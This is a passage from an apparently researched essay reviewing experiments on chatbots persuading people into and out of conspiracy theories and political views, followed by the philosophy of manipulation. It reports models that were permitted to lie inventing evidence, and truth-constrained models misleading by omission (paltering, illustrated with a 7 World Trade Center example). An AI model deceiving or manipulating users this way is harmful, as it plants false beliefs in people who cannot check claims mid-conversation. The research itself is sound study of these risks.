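Belief that fraud had changed the result was 3.7 points lower after conversations about people's claims than after that bare contradiction, and 2.8 points lower after conversations that also drew on their values. Secretly drawing on people's values therefore gave the model no measurable advantage, but both versions included factual arguments, and nobody tested an appeal to values alone. The result is welcome because this kind of hidden tailoring is close to what people fear from political advertising, but it comes from one experiment on one topic.

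In the second experiment, Hopkins and colleagues found that the bare contradiction had practically no effect on people's confidence in their own claim about the election, compared with a conversation about cats and dogs. Conversations that addressed the claim lowered confidence by 4.4 points. An AI's disagreement alone was evidently not enough to change these people's minds about what they had said.

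The evidence for tailoring arguments to a person's reasons is less direct than its central role in the 2024 study would suggest. Costello, Rabb and colleagues found that a conversation worked much better than a fact list after the attempt on Trump's life, but the conversation was also longer and interactive. The single-message experiment makes interaction a less likely explanation. A more direct test would compare two messages of equal length and quality, only one of which answered the reader's own evidence, but none of these studies ran one.

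### Does it help to be a machine?

People might defer to an AI because they think it has no political side, or because admitting a mistake to a computer is less embarrassing. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people. All of them talked with GPT-4o, but the researchers told some it was an AI and others it was an expert. They also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like style. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and neither the label nor the style made a significant difference.

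Many participants believed the label. In the expert group, 45% later wrote about their partner in terms that clearly implied a human, and 21% suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

Costello and colleagues conclude that the effect does not rely on deference to AI. That follows, but it doesn't rule out deference altogether, because people also defer to experts. Boissin and colleagues compared an AI with an expert, and a participant might reasonably believe either one, so deference to each could produce the same result.

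A later experiment gave the supposed human partners less impressive credentials. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited 554 British and American participants with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines, who each named a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. The researchers told one group that their partner was an AI, a label they expected to help, and the other that it was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the replies for both groups. According to the paper's supplement, a second copy of the model then rewrote all the replies, with instructions to remove compliments, add small grammatical errors and "dial down the overwhelming amount of information".

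Belief fell by 7.1 points among people who thought they were talking to an AI and by 12.9 among those who thought they were talking to a human. A control group, which discussed the fire service, became 0.8 points more confident. The AI's authority probably doesn't explain its persuasiveness, because the supposed human was more persuasive about virology despite being presented as a social worker in training. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral and the AI as more threatening to their freedom, for instance by trying to make a decision for them. The researchers found that perceived neutrality could account statistically for much of the gap between the two groups. But they measured it after the conversation, and people may call a partner neutral because they have come to agree with it.

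The comparison is flawed because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human and kept 182 who didn't, so the human-label group may contain unusually trusting people. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the two labels would be equal only if the 87 had become about five points more convinced of their theory, on average.

The two label experiments disagree on whether the source matters, but they differ in several respects. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may be more cautious about AI when the subject is their health, and that public opinion of chatbots has worsened. Either explanation could be right. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a model is less persuasive when people see it as politically biased. None of the three experiments suggests that an AI label makes a chatbot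 especially persuasive to people in general.

### People who trust AI move further

As Costello and colleagues found in 2024, people who trust AI or institutions more change their minds more. In *Just the Facts*, they combined both 2024 experiments with a new one (2,594 people in total) and estimated the effect at different levels of trust. It was 14.1 points for people with average trust in AI, 17.4 for those one standard deviation above average and 10.7 for those one below. People at that lower level roughly "somewhat disagree" that they generally trust new AI technologies, so most of the effect remains even among people who describe themselves as wary.

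In the four 2026 experiments on promoting and countering conspiracy theories, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the model argued, whether or not it was right. Each additional standard deviation of trust was associated with a gap 5.4 points wider between people whom a model had argued into a theory and people whom it had argued out of one. These results make it harder to argue that trust simply helps people accept good evidence, although the earlier findings are compatible with that explanation.

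People who used AI more often changed their minds less, by 4.2 points for each standard deviation of use. Perhaps they have seen chatbots make confident mistakes. But the researchers did not assign anyone to use AI or to trust it, so the result doesn't show that experience with chatbots makes people harder to persuade. Some other difference between these people may be responsible.

These findings fit the label experiments. Telling people they are talking to an AI may encourage some and put off others, leaving little average benefit or even a loss. It is not irrational to give more weight to a source one considers reliable, as people do with doctors and encyclopaedias. But a general attitude to "technologies like ChatGPT" is no evidence of whether a particular model is being honest in a particular conversation.

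### Evidence and what looks like evidence

Suppose someone doubts the moon landings because the flag seems to wave where there is no air, and a chatbot replies that the flag hung from a horizontal rod. The person can judge for themselves that a rod would explain the picture. This is real reasoning, since a story about an astronaut's courage would not explain the flag. But unless they look it up, they have only the chatbot's word that there was a rod.

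*Just the Facts* offers good evidence that people judge whether an argument bears on their reasons, but almost none that they can judge whether its claims are true. Believers responded to arguments that addressed their reasons and barely responded to emotional appeals, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they hold their theories only for comfort. But a false claim could have addressed those reasons equally well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues argue that people "cannot audit veracity mid-conversation", and the speed of the exchanges supports this. At the pace of the 2024 conversations, 26 claims in a little over eight minutes is about one every 20 seconds, including the time participants spent typing and waiting. When the researchers allowed a model to lie, it raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it could lower it.

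People notice to some extent whether evidence is relevant, but material that has little bearing on a claim can still shift their opinion of it. Smith School of Business' *Can this new way to fight misinformation work* describes experiments in which more than 1,000 people judged 22 news claims, some of them true. Clear, relevant evidence from the fact-checking site PolitiFact made them six or seven percentage points better at telling true claims from false ones. Irrelevant or weakly related evidence only made them more doubtful. The researchers had selected the evidence, so participants did not need to ask whether it was genuine.

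*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with an AI lowered belief in false claims but built no lasting skill at recognising them. Such a skill should help people judge the next claim without a chatbot's help.

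## Can the same method make people believe conspiracy theories?

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. They kept the basic format of the 2024 study but randomly assigned participants to talk with a model that tried either to lower their belief, which the researchers call debunking, or to raise it, which they call bunking. If people can tell sound arguments from unsound ones during such a conversation, debunking should change their beliefs more than bunking does, at least when the theory is false. The researchers found practically no such truth advantage in the first two experiments.

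The researchers asked participants for theories they felt unsure about, because someone who is already certain of a theory can't come to believe it much more. Participants described the theory and gave their reasons for and against it. An AI classifier checked that the answers sounded uncertain, and the analysis kept only people whose first rating was between 25 and 75. Participants could send the model up to ten messages and stop after two. The topics included the Kennedy assassination, the attacks of 11 September, election fraud and the origin of COVID-19.

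### When the model was free to lie

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with most of its safeguards removed, and the system prompt allowed it to lie and invent evidence. Bunking raised belief by 13.6 points, and debunking lowered it by 12.1. To test whether the missing safeguards explained this, the second experiment used nearly the same prompt with the standard GPT-4o that OpenAI offered to paying customers. Bunking raised belief by 11.9 points, and debunking lowered it by 12.9. OpenAI's ordinary safety training evidently did little to stop GPT-4o from arguing for a conspiracy theory or to make its arguments less persuasive.

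The researchers also checked the models' accuracy. One AI model split each conversation into factual claims, and another searched the web and scored each one from 0 (completely false) to 100 (completely true). The accuracy scores below come from the January 2026 version of the paper, which covered the first three experiments. The changes in belief come from the July version.

| Model and instructions | Change after bunking (points) | Change after debunking (points) | Accuracy when bunking | Accuracy when debunking |
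|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards, free to lie | +13.6 | −12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| Standard GPT-4o, free to lie | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.55 | −10.98 | 90 | 91 |

Bunking was less accurate than debunking in the first two experiments, but it wasn't mostly lies. In the first, about 20% of the claims made for conspiracy theories scored below 40, as did 10% of the claims made against them. The latter is a much worse record than the model's in the 2024 study, though the two checks used different methods, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, the model, which had permission to lie, seems to have done so at times even when arguing for the more accurate side.

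The conversations also slightly affected beliefs beyond the theory discussed. Participants rated 15 general statements about conspiracies before and after the conversation. With the standard GPT-4o, their agreement rose slightly after bunking and fell slightly after debunking. In all three experiments in the January version, people who had agreed with more of these statements at the start responded less to debunking, relative to bunking. People who trusted AI more tended to change their beliefs more in both directions.

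Participants had little sense that anything was wrong. In the first two experiments, they rated the bunking model's arguments as stronger than the debunking model's, and they rated the bunking model as more collaborative, more informative and about equally biased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after bunking.

However, the July version also reports that participants rated debunking higher than bunking across the pooled experiments, counting only conversations in which the model had argued as instructed. The abstract mentions only the finding in favour of bunking.

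The pooled analysis includes a model instructed to be accurate, which may have made a less impressive case for conspiracy theories. It also loses one benefit of random assignment, because models refused to bunk more often than they refused to debunk, so the theories remaining in each condition may differ. It would be rash to conclude that people generally prefer a chatbot that promotes conspiracies. But the ratings from the first two experiments show that we can't tell whether a conversation is honest from how pleasant and informative people find it.

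### Telling the model to be accurate

For the third experiment, the researchers added a truth constraint, an instruction to make only accurate claims. They still told GPT-4o to use every persuasive tool it had, but "without lying or inventing evidence". The rule applied whether the model was arguing for or against a conspiracy theory, and the researchers specified in the prompt that it held even if the plot had never happened.

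Bunking became much weaker, raising belief by 4.55 points, against 11.9 for the same model in the second experiment. Debunking still lowered belief by 10.98 points, and the researchers found no reliable difference from its effect in the earlier experiments, so ruling out lies did little to weaken it. Most of the false claims in the second experiment can't have come from gaps in the model's knowledge, because a short instruction raised the accuracy of bunking from 77 to 90.

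Part of the change came from refusals. According to the January version, the truth-constrained GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in about 85% of the bunking conversations and tried to debunk it in over 99% of the debunking ones. The researchers read 60 of the conversations that an AI judge had marked as failed attempts. Often the model started by arguing for the theory, then presented accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in conversations where the model did not comply.

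The arguments were also weaker when the model did comply. If 15% of the conversations lowered belief by about 14 points and the overall average was a rise of 4.55, the other 85% must have raised belief by roughly 8 points, about 4 points less than in the second experiment. Weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of the lost effect, and refusals for the rest. This split is rough, because GPT-4o may have refused mainly on the theories that were hardest to defend, where bunking would have worked less well anyway.

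Costello, Pelrine and colleagues attribute the 8-point rise, which occurred with almost no false claims, to paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. For example, someone promoting the theory that explosives brought down 7 World Trade Center, a skyscraper near the Twin Towers, could truthfully say that no plane hit the building, that it collapsed hours after the towers, and that official investigators found it had been in free fall for more than two seconds. They would be leaving out that debris from the North Tower had set the building on fire, that the fires burned for nearly seven hours without enough water to fight them, and that the same investigators traced the collapse to the heat. A listener could check every statement, find no error, and still end up with a false belief.

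The accuracy scores suggest that this was common. In the quarter of each experiment's bunking conversations where the model's claims were most accurate on average, belief still rose by 13.4 points in the first experiment, 9.7 in the second and 8.2 in the third. Those conversations weren't chosen at random, so some may have been about theories with more true evidence behind them. But a substantial effect evidently didn't require falsehoods.

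Paltering is hard for fact-checkers to catch because they usually assess one claim at a time, as the fact-checker in the 2024 study did. To catch it, they would have to ask what the model left out and whether the missing facts would change a reasonable person's view.

The truth constraint also has a more practical weakness. It was part of the system prompt, which a chatbot's operator can change. It can restrain an operator who is careless or wants to persuade honestly, but not one who intends to deceive. Protection against deliberate misuse would have to come from the model's training.

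### Newer models and their refusals

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the researchers ran a fourth experiment with four newer models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. All had their standard safeguards, and the prompt again allowed lying. Among the models that would argue both sides, the researchers found no consistent truth advantage.

GPT-5.2, by contrast, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to persuade. A refusal alone would hardly have lowered belief that much, so GPT-5.2 must have argued against the theories. Costello and colleagues measured a similar fall of 14.6 points in *Just the Facts* when they asked the same model to debunk conspiracy theories, although their participants were believers and had more belief to lose.

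This is good news for anyone worried about propaganda, since a major company had released a model that resisted an explicit instruction to spread it. But it also means that the person writing the prompt no longer fully controlled the direction of persuasion, because the outcome depended on OpenAI's training. That is less reassuring when the conspiracy theory is true.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested more broadly whether models will try to persuade people. It did not measure whether anyone believed them. The paper comes from researchers working with FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, and shares several authors with the bunking paper. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models almost never complied with requests to persuade on extreme topics such as radicalisation, whereas Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request,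 without special tricks.

Models refused to promote conspiracy theories less often than they refused the extreme topics. Kowal and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or persuade people to undermine human control of AI. Earlier models almost never refused. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's next version, refused almost always in the bunking experiment. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain part of the increase, but safeguards against this kind of request can clearly change a great deal within a few months.

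Those safeguards are largely missing from models that anyone can download and run. In a short student project for a course on AI safety, Begmuratov (2026) gave four such models 100 statements promoting conspiracy theories, and the models tried to persuade users in 85% to 100% of cases. Safety training also worked less well in small models when the language was Uzbek, which has far less training text than English. The project is too small to show how common the problem is, but its results fit the earlier ones. A company also can't monitor or withdraw a model that is already running on someone else's computer.

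Most people who ask a chatbot about a rumour use one that nobody has told to mislead them. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test of such chatbots by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. They turned false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia into questions for popular chatbots and search engines. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat falsehoods uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots.

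So the same kind of product can correct a false story when a member of the public asks about it and promote one when its operator tells it to. Huo reported on chatbots available in the summer of 2026, after the bunking experiments, but good answers to ordinary questions don't show whether those chatbots would refuse an order to deceive. Several companies have since released newer models. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 behaved differently, so a new model may not behave like the one before it.

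### Where the truth had an advantage

When models could lie, debunking and bunking had similar average effects, but debunking produced more of the very large shifts in belief. A large shift is more likely to make someone dismiss a theory they had found plausible, while a small one may never affect what they do. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage in producing lasting or consequential changes of mind, but they say this needs more research, which seems right.

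Corrections also worked, leaving belief lower than it had been before the bunking conversation. After that conversation, participants read that the AI might have given them false information and answered questions to show they had understood. They then talked with a second AI, which had the full text of the earlier conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim in detail.

That result is reassuring for the participants, whom the researchers had deliberately misled, but it is weaker evidence about people outside a laboratory. The correction came within minutes, addressed the exact claims each person had heard, and followed an admission that the first AI had been part of an experiment. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would probably get none of this. It was also more obvious than in the 2024 study which answer the researchers now wanted, so some of the fall in belief may be due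 to politeness.

The instructions for the correction were also written as if the claims had been false. But the researchers had asked for theories that people were uncertain about, and had not screened out those that might be true. The origin of COVID-19, for example, is still disputed. If a correction on such a subject leaves someone believing a theory less than they did at the start, they may be more confident that it is false than the evidence justifies.

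Debunking and bunking differed most clearly when participants wrote mock social media posts. Debunking greatly improved the posts, while bunking had little effect on them, even though it had changed participants' beliefs. One plausible reason is that people worry about their reputation. Someone who has moved from 50 to 63 on a conspiracy theory still has serious doubts and may not want to endorse it in front of friends, while sharing a correction is less embarrassing.

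If people behave this way on real platforms, debunking would spread beyond the person in the conversation and bunking mostly wouldn't. This could matter more to the public than a difference of a few points in private belief. However, participants wrote the posts only as an exercise, without a real audience. People also act on beliefs they never post about, such as when they decide whether to get vaccinated.

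### Uncertain people and missing comparisons

The experiments had no control group that talked about an unrelated subject, but random assignment still makes the comparison between bunking and debunking sound. In the first experiment, the two groups ended up about 26 points apart, and the assigned direction is the only likely cause. It is less certain how much of that gap each side produced. In the control groups of the 2024 study, ratings fell by a point or two without any argument about the theory. If the same happened here, the effect of bunking was slightly larger than reported and the effect of debunking slightly smaller. The problem is probably small, since people who start near the middle of a scale have no obvious direction to drift in.

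The choice of uncertain participants matters more, because the results don't show whether a chatbot could convince someone who firmly rejects a conspiracy theory, or how committed believers respond to debunking. The 2024 study is better evidence about committed believers. People with no settled view may also know little about the subject, which would make it harder for them to spot a weak argument.

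Some evidence suggests that prior confidence makes a difference. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions about science, probability and logic, each with one correct answer out of two. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Arguments for the right answer were more persuasive than arguments for the wrong one only when participants had been very confident in their first answers. If the same is true of conspiracy theories, experiments limited to uncertain people would miss any such advantage among people with firmer views. Nobody has yet tested AI arguments for conspiracy theories on people with firmer views.

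Jones and colleagues also looked at whether people learn which adviser to trust. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned quickly. They went along with a consistently accurate model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. When the researchers withheld the answers, the wrong model persuaded people 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%. The researchers treat the two as equally persuasive, so the difference may well be chance. Even after four conversations in a row with a model that was always wrong, these participants were not on their guard in the fifth.

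The questions were on subjects such as physics puzzles, where people have little at stake, and the 123 participants in the first of the four experiments were psychology students. But conversations about conspiracy theories involve a similar lack of feedback. Nobody gives people the right answer after they discuss the Kennedy assassination with a chatbot, and a person who has been misled may go on trusting the same chatbot about the next subject.

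Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, but in *Just the Facts*, building rapport had no clear link to how much people changed their beliefs. Both findings are correlations, and the participants were in different situations. Believers in a conspiracy theory had reasons that a model could answer, while many people solving a physics puzzle were close to guessing and may have had little to judge by except the adviser's manner.

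It is also unclear how long the effects of bunking last. The researchers had to correct the misled participants straight after the conversation, so they could not check whether the new belief would have lasted two months, as the changes in the 2024 study did. Bunked beliefs might fade faster because people would run into contrary evidence, or they might just as well last, because someone newly interested in a conspiracy theory can easily find websites and videos that support it.

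### Does more persuasive mean less accurate?

The bunking experiments varied the side a model argued for. Two large studies of political persuasion, both published in December 2025, are more informative about a different risk, that making a model more persuasive is enough to make it less truthful. The larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science*. They had British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues and rate their agreement with a stance before and after. They also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

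Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved opinion by 10.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 8.3 for only telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to a person's moral values did less well. Strategies that produced more checkable claims persuaded more, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim.

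Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the share fell when the researchers asked the models for more facts. For a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, it fell from 78% under the other strategies to 62%. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. An AI with web search scored the claims for accuracy. On a sample, its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, so the decline is unlikely to be a fault of the automated checking.

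Further training also reduced accuracy. The researchers trained one model to predict which replies would change people's opinions, then used it to pick the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each step. With openly available models, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Two releases of GPT-4o differed more. The March 2025 release was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 release, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI had not said what it changed, so outsiders can't tell whether a single change caused both differences.

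Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive options would move opinion by 15.9 points, with 30% of the claims inaccurate. Across all their conditions, opinion moved by an average of 9.4 points, and an average of 16% of the claims were inaccurate.

The evidence suggests that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. Once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims, a higher number of inaccurate claims was not associated with greater persuasion. They also told one model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than when it was given the ordinary instruction to use facts. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain also said that neither of the political studies contains the claim that inaccurate information is more persuasive.

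The fabrication test is weak evidence of how false claims affect persuasion, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. One form of training raised accuracy by almost five percentage points with no loss of persuasiveness, so the trade-off between the two isn't inevitable. A model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes probably runs out of well-supported ones and starts adding unreliable ones.

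The difference in subject may explain why this result differs from the third bunking experiment, in which a ban on false claims reduced the model's effect by more than half. Most political policies have plenty of true arguments for and against them, so a persuader on either side doesn't need to make things up. A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, and if it didn't happen, there is limited good evidence for it. If this explanation is right, a truth constraint should restrain people who promote false factual claims much more than people who campaign for a policy.

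In the British study, giving a model information about the person, including in some versions their own explanation of their view, increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average. Tailoring seems to matter little for political opinions, though it may help more when a model can respond to a believer's specific evidence for a conspiracy theory. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect on their opinions remained. That is a substantial change for one short conversation, but the fall in conspiracy belief in the 2024 experiments was much more durable, with almost all of it remaining after two months.

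Even skilled human opponents may not be able to keep such models in check. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with 56 elite debaters, including four former world champions, who chose the issues themselves and were paid to research them for about eight hours on average. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The experiment measured each side's persuasiveness separately, so it doesn't show how well a debater could undo an AI's persuasion, though it suggests that few people could match an AI in a written exchange.

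The other political study is *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues. In experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, chatbots argued for one of the leading candidates. Nature Asia (2025), a site run by the journal's publisher, reports that evidence about policy was more persuasive than arguments about the candidates' personalities. In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they supported the candidate on the political right.

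In a *Nature* commentary on the study, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that models may exploit imbalances in the information they have and so spread errors unevenly, even when explicitly told to be truthful. In the bunking experiment, such an instruction brought both sides to about the same accuracy for GPT-4o, but the elections show that it may not always do so. A chatbot that followed the same rule for every candidate could still mislead one group of voters more than another, without anyone intending it.

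An AI can palter even if all its claims are accurate. David Rand, who co-authored both political studies and the conspiracy experiments, told AIhub that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". Telling people that the AI aims to persuade them does not fully protect them either. According to Nature Asia, participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and many changed their minds anyway.

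## When does persuasion by argument respect a person's autonomy?

Philosophers have mostly treated rational persuasion as the harmless alternative to coercion and manipulation. A threat takes away people's acceptable choices and a trick distorts how they choose, but an argument leaves the decision to them, since they can reject it if they find it weak. According to Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, this standard view rests on the idea that persuaders respect people's autonomy and do nothing wrong as long as people can still make up their own minds.

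Defenders of the standard view seldom define rational persuasion, so Mitchell and Douglas give four conditions that together are enough for it. The persuader brings someone to adopt an attitude, such as a belief, only by giving reasons for it. The person adopts the attitude because they recognise at least some of those reasons, and the persuader intends all of this. Hypnosis and threats clearly don't qualify. A less obvious failure is a phone call in which you tell a friend that her old phone is insecure. She doesn't care about security, but while you talk she notices how bad the sound is and decides to replace the phone for that reason, which is a good one but not one you gave her.

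Mitchell and Douglas use "reason" to mean a fact that actually counts in favour of the attitude. An invented statistic is not a reason in this sense, however convincing it sounds, so a persuader who relies on one doesn't meet their conditions. But the persuader need not be neutral. Mitchell and Douglas imagine a climate expert who sets out to convince a sceptic by going through the evidence on both sides, confident that it is strong enough. The fixed goal in the 2024 system prompt is therefore compatible with rational persuasion but doesn't guarantee it.

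### What makes influence manipulative?

If rational persuasion is acceptable because it differs from manipulation, we need to know what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists everyday tactics that people call manipulative, including guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration and playing on someone's fears. A good definition should cover these without counting every appeal to emotion as manipulation.

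Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, whom the Encyclopedia quotes, define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This explains why manipulation seems hostile to reason, since people can't examine an influence they haven't noticed. But nagging is a standard example of manipulation, and a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the method nor the aim. Guilt trips and peer pressure are usually just as obvious. If these are manipulative, then influence can be manipulative even when people are told about it.

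In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) rejects what he describes as the dominant view, that manipulators bypass or subvert their target's ability to reason. One of his counterexamples is a politician who doubts the existence of God but quotes Scripture to win over religious voters. The tactic works only because the voters reason, inferring that the candidate shares their values and treating this as grounds for voting for him.

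The politician arguably subverts the voters' reasoning by misleading them about himself, but in another of Gorin's cases nobody lies. Jacques believes in God and has concluded, after long reflection, that life without God would not be worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents the strongest arguments against God's existence in the hope that Jacques will kill himself, and Jacques does. James exploits no bias and does nothing to stop Jacques from thinking calmly. Gorin concludes that one person can manipulate another using only good reasons or sound arguments. The case shows that good arguments are not enough to make an influence respectful, because James cared about his arguments only as a means to the money. This holds even if, as a critic could answer, James did something far worse than manipulate Jacques and still persuaded him by argument.

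Loosening the dominant view to count any non-rational influence as manipulation would condemn too much. The Encyclopedia gives the example of dressing up for a job interview. An interviewer can learn very little from one smart outfit about what an applicant is like at work, yet it would be odd to accuse every well-dressed applicant of manipulation.

In 1996, Robert Noggle proposed that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello in both ways, by giving him a false belief and unwarranted jealousy. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but rejects it. The difficulty is again in explaining manipulation by pressure. A teenager who gives in to friends and smokes may know exactly what cigarettes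 do and what the friends will think, so it is hard to find the faulty mental state. Noggle has since widened the theory to say that such pressure leads people into a different mistake, acting against their own better judgement.

Philosophers also disagree about which standard determines whether a mental state is faulty. On Noggle's 1996 version, the manipulator must regard the state as faulty, whereas other philosophers apply an objective standard. If a sincere believer talks a friend into a false conspiracy theory, this isn't manipulation on the 1996 version, because the advice is helpful by the believer's own standards, but it may be manipulation on an objective version.

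In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Michael Klenk faults manipulators for not caring whether their methods reveal to people any reason to do, think or feel what the manipulators want. Claudia Mills had earlier made a similar point, that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers" and will use a bad reason as readily as a good one if it works. Klenk's account can also cover software that has no intention to deceive anyone. An algorithm that keeps whatever content changes people's behaviour may end up using methods that we would call manipulative in a person.

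The well-dressed applicant is a problem for this account too, because few applicants consider whether a suit reveals a reason to hire them. The account may also miss some manipulators, because a persuader can care about giving people good reasons and still mislead them by hiding other reasons.

Because every definition of manipulation has a counterexample, some philosophers think a general definition matters less than it seems. Anne Barnhill recommends identifying the feature of an influence that makes people suspicious and asking whether that feature is a problem. This approach is sensible for persuasion by argument, where people may disagree about the word "manipulation" but still agree on what someone did wrong.

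### Can good reasons wrong the person who hears them?

George Tsai argued in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) that they can. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, discusses Tsai's example of Claire, who is choosing between law school and graduate study in philosophy. Her father, Peter, bombards her with arguments for law school, and they may well be good ones. Tsai's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

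1. For some decisions, it matters that the choice is the person's own as well as that it is a good one.
2. Someone who offers reasons at the wrong time or in the wrong way adds personal pressure to whatever force the reasons have.
3. This pressure makes it harder for the person to engage directly with the reasons.
4. Offering good reasons can therefore interfere with a person's autonomy.

Mitchell and Douglas add that unrequested advice can be insulting, because it suggests that the other person would not have worked out the answer alone. They think the insult is worse when the advice comes too late, because it then implies that the person has already got the answer wrong.

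In McKenna's medical example, a doctor presses a patient to use a particular device. The doctor argues well for it but can't say much about its cost or inconvenience to someone living with the condition. The doctor also controls which treatments the patient can get. The patient might be entirely rational to agree, but for McKenna that doesn't show that the doctor was right to press the point. Showing that a change of mind is rational therefore doesn't settle whether someone was entitled to bring it about.

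The best reply to Tsai is that the argument depends on the kind of question. Claire's career is hers to choose, and an option could be right for her partly because she chose it, but whether astronauts landed on the moon has the same answer for everyone, and reaching a mistaken answer on one's own doesn't make it any better. Keeping quiet can also be a failure of respect. Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice at one extreme and places the failure to offer helpful advice at the other. Tsai's objection therefore has limited force against a factual discussion that someone has agreed to have. It is stronger when the factual question is tied to a personal decision, such as whether to get vaccinated, or when the persuader has power over the listener.

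Mitchell and Douglas make a broader case against the standard view. They start from five features that philosophers use to explain why coercion, deception or manipulation is wrong: the influence interferes with autonomy, leads people into mistakes, treats them as less than equals or harms them, or the influencer has no standing to exert it. They hold that any influence with one of these features is wrong to some extent, although a stronger consideration may still justify it. They conclude that some rational persuasion is wrong to some extent, because an influence can meet all four conditions for rational persuasion and still have one of these features.

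Most of the argument defends the second premise. In one of their cases, Charles wants to know whether a nearby shop is open. Daphne has just seen that it is closed, but wants him to think it is open. She tells him, truthfully, that it normally opens at this time, that the sign in the window lists these hours and that it is a weekday. Each statement is evidence that the shop is open, and Charles concludes that it is open because of that evidence. This is paltering, and on their definition it is also rational persuasion.

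Mitchell and Douglas also borrow an example from Mills about a politician who talks about jobs to conservative workers and about gay rights to a gay and lesbian group. Mills finds this acceptable because no speech can cover everything. Mitchell and Douglas object that the politician leaves out whatever would lose votes, including policies that the audience would care about. The case shows that tailoring a speech to the audience's actual concerns can be completely fair to them, but becomes unfair when the speaker uses knowledge of the audience to decide what to hide from them.

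A defender of the standard view could say that Daphne's fault is deception and that real rational persuasion requires presenting the evidence fairly. Mitchell and Douglas would partly agree, since they claim only that giving reasons doesn't prevent such persuasion from being wrong, not that it makes it wrong. The standard view may well be true under this stricter definition, but it is much harder to apply. To tell whether someone was using rational persuasion, we would have to know what they left out, as well as whether their reasons were true and the listener responded to them.

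Selective evidence can influence people considerably even when the other side has a much stronger case. Mitchell and Douglas cite an experiment by van der Linden and colleagues in which some participants learned that 97% of climate scientists accept that humans are causing climate change. The same participants also saw a petition against the idea with 31,000 signatures from supposed scientists. The two cancelled each other out, so these participants' estimates of the scientific consensus ended up about where they had started.

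### Leaving out true facts that might mislead

In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) considers a more sympathetic persuader than Daphne, who wanted Charles to believe something false. This persuader sincerely believes her claim, has good grounds for it and gives sound arguments. But she deliberately avoids mentioning a true fact that her listener might wrongly take as important evidence against the claim, and the listener has no compelling reason to expect this omission. Breakey calls this rational manipulation. In his example, Anna defends a strong pro-choice position on abortion and doesn't mention certain facts of fetal development because she thinks they would lead Bob to the wrong conclusion.

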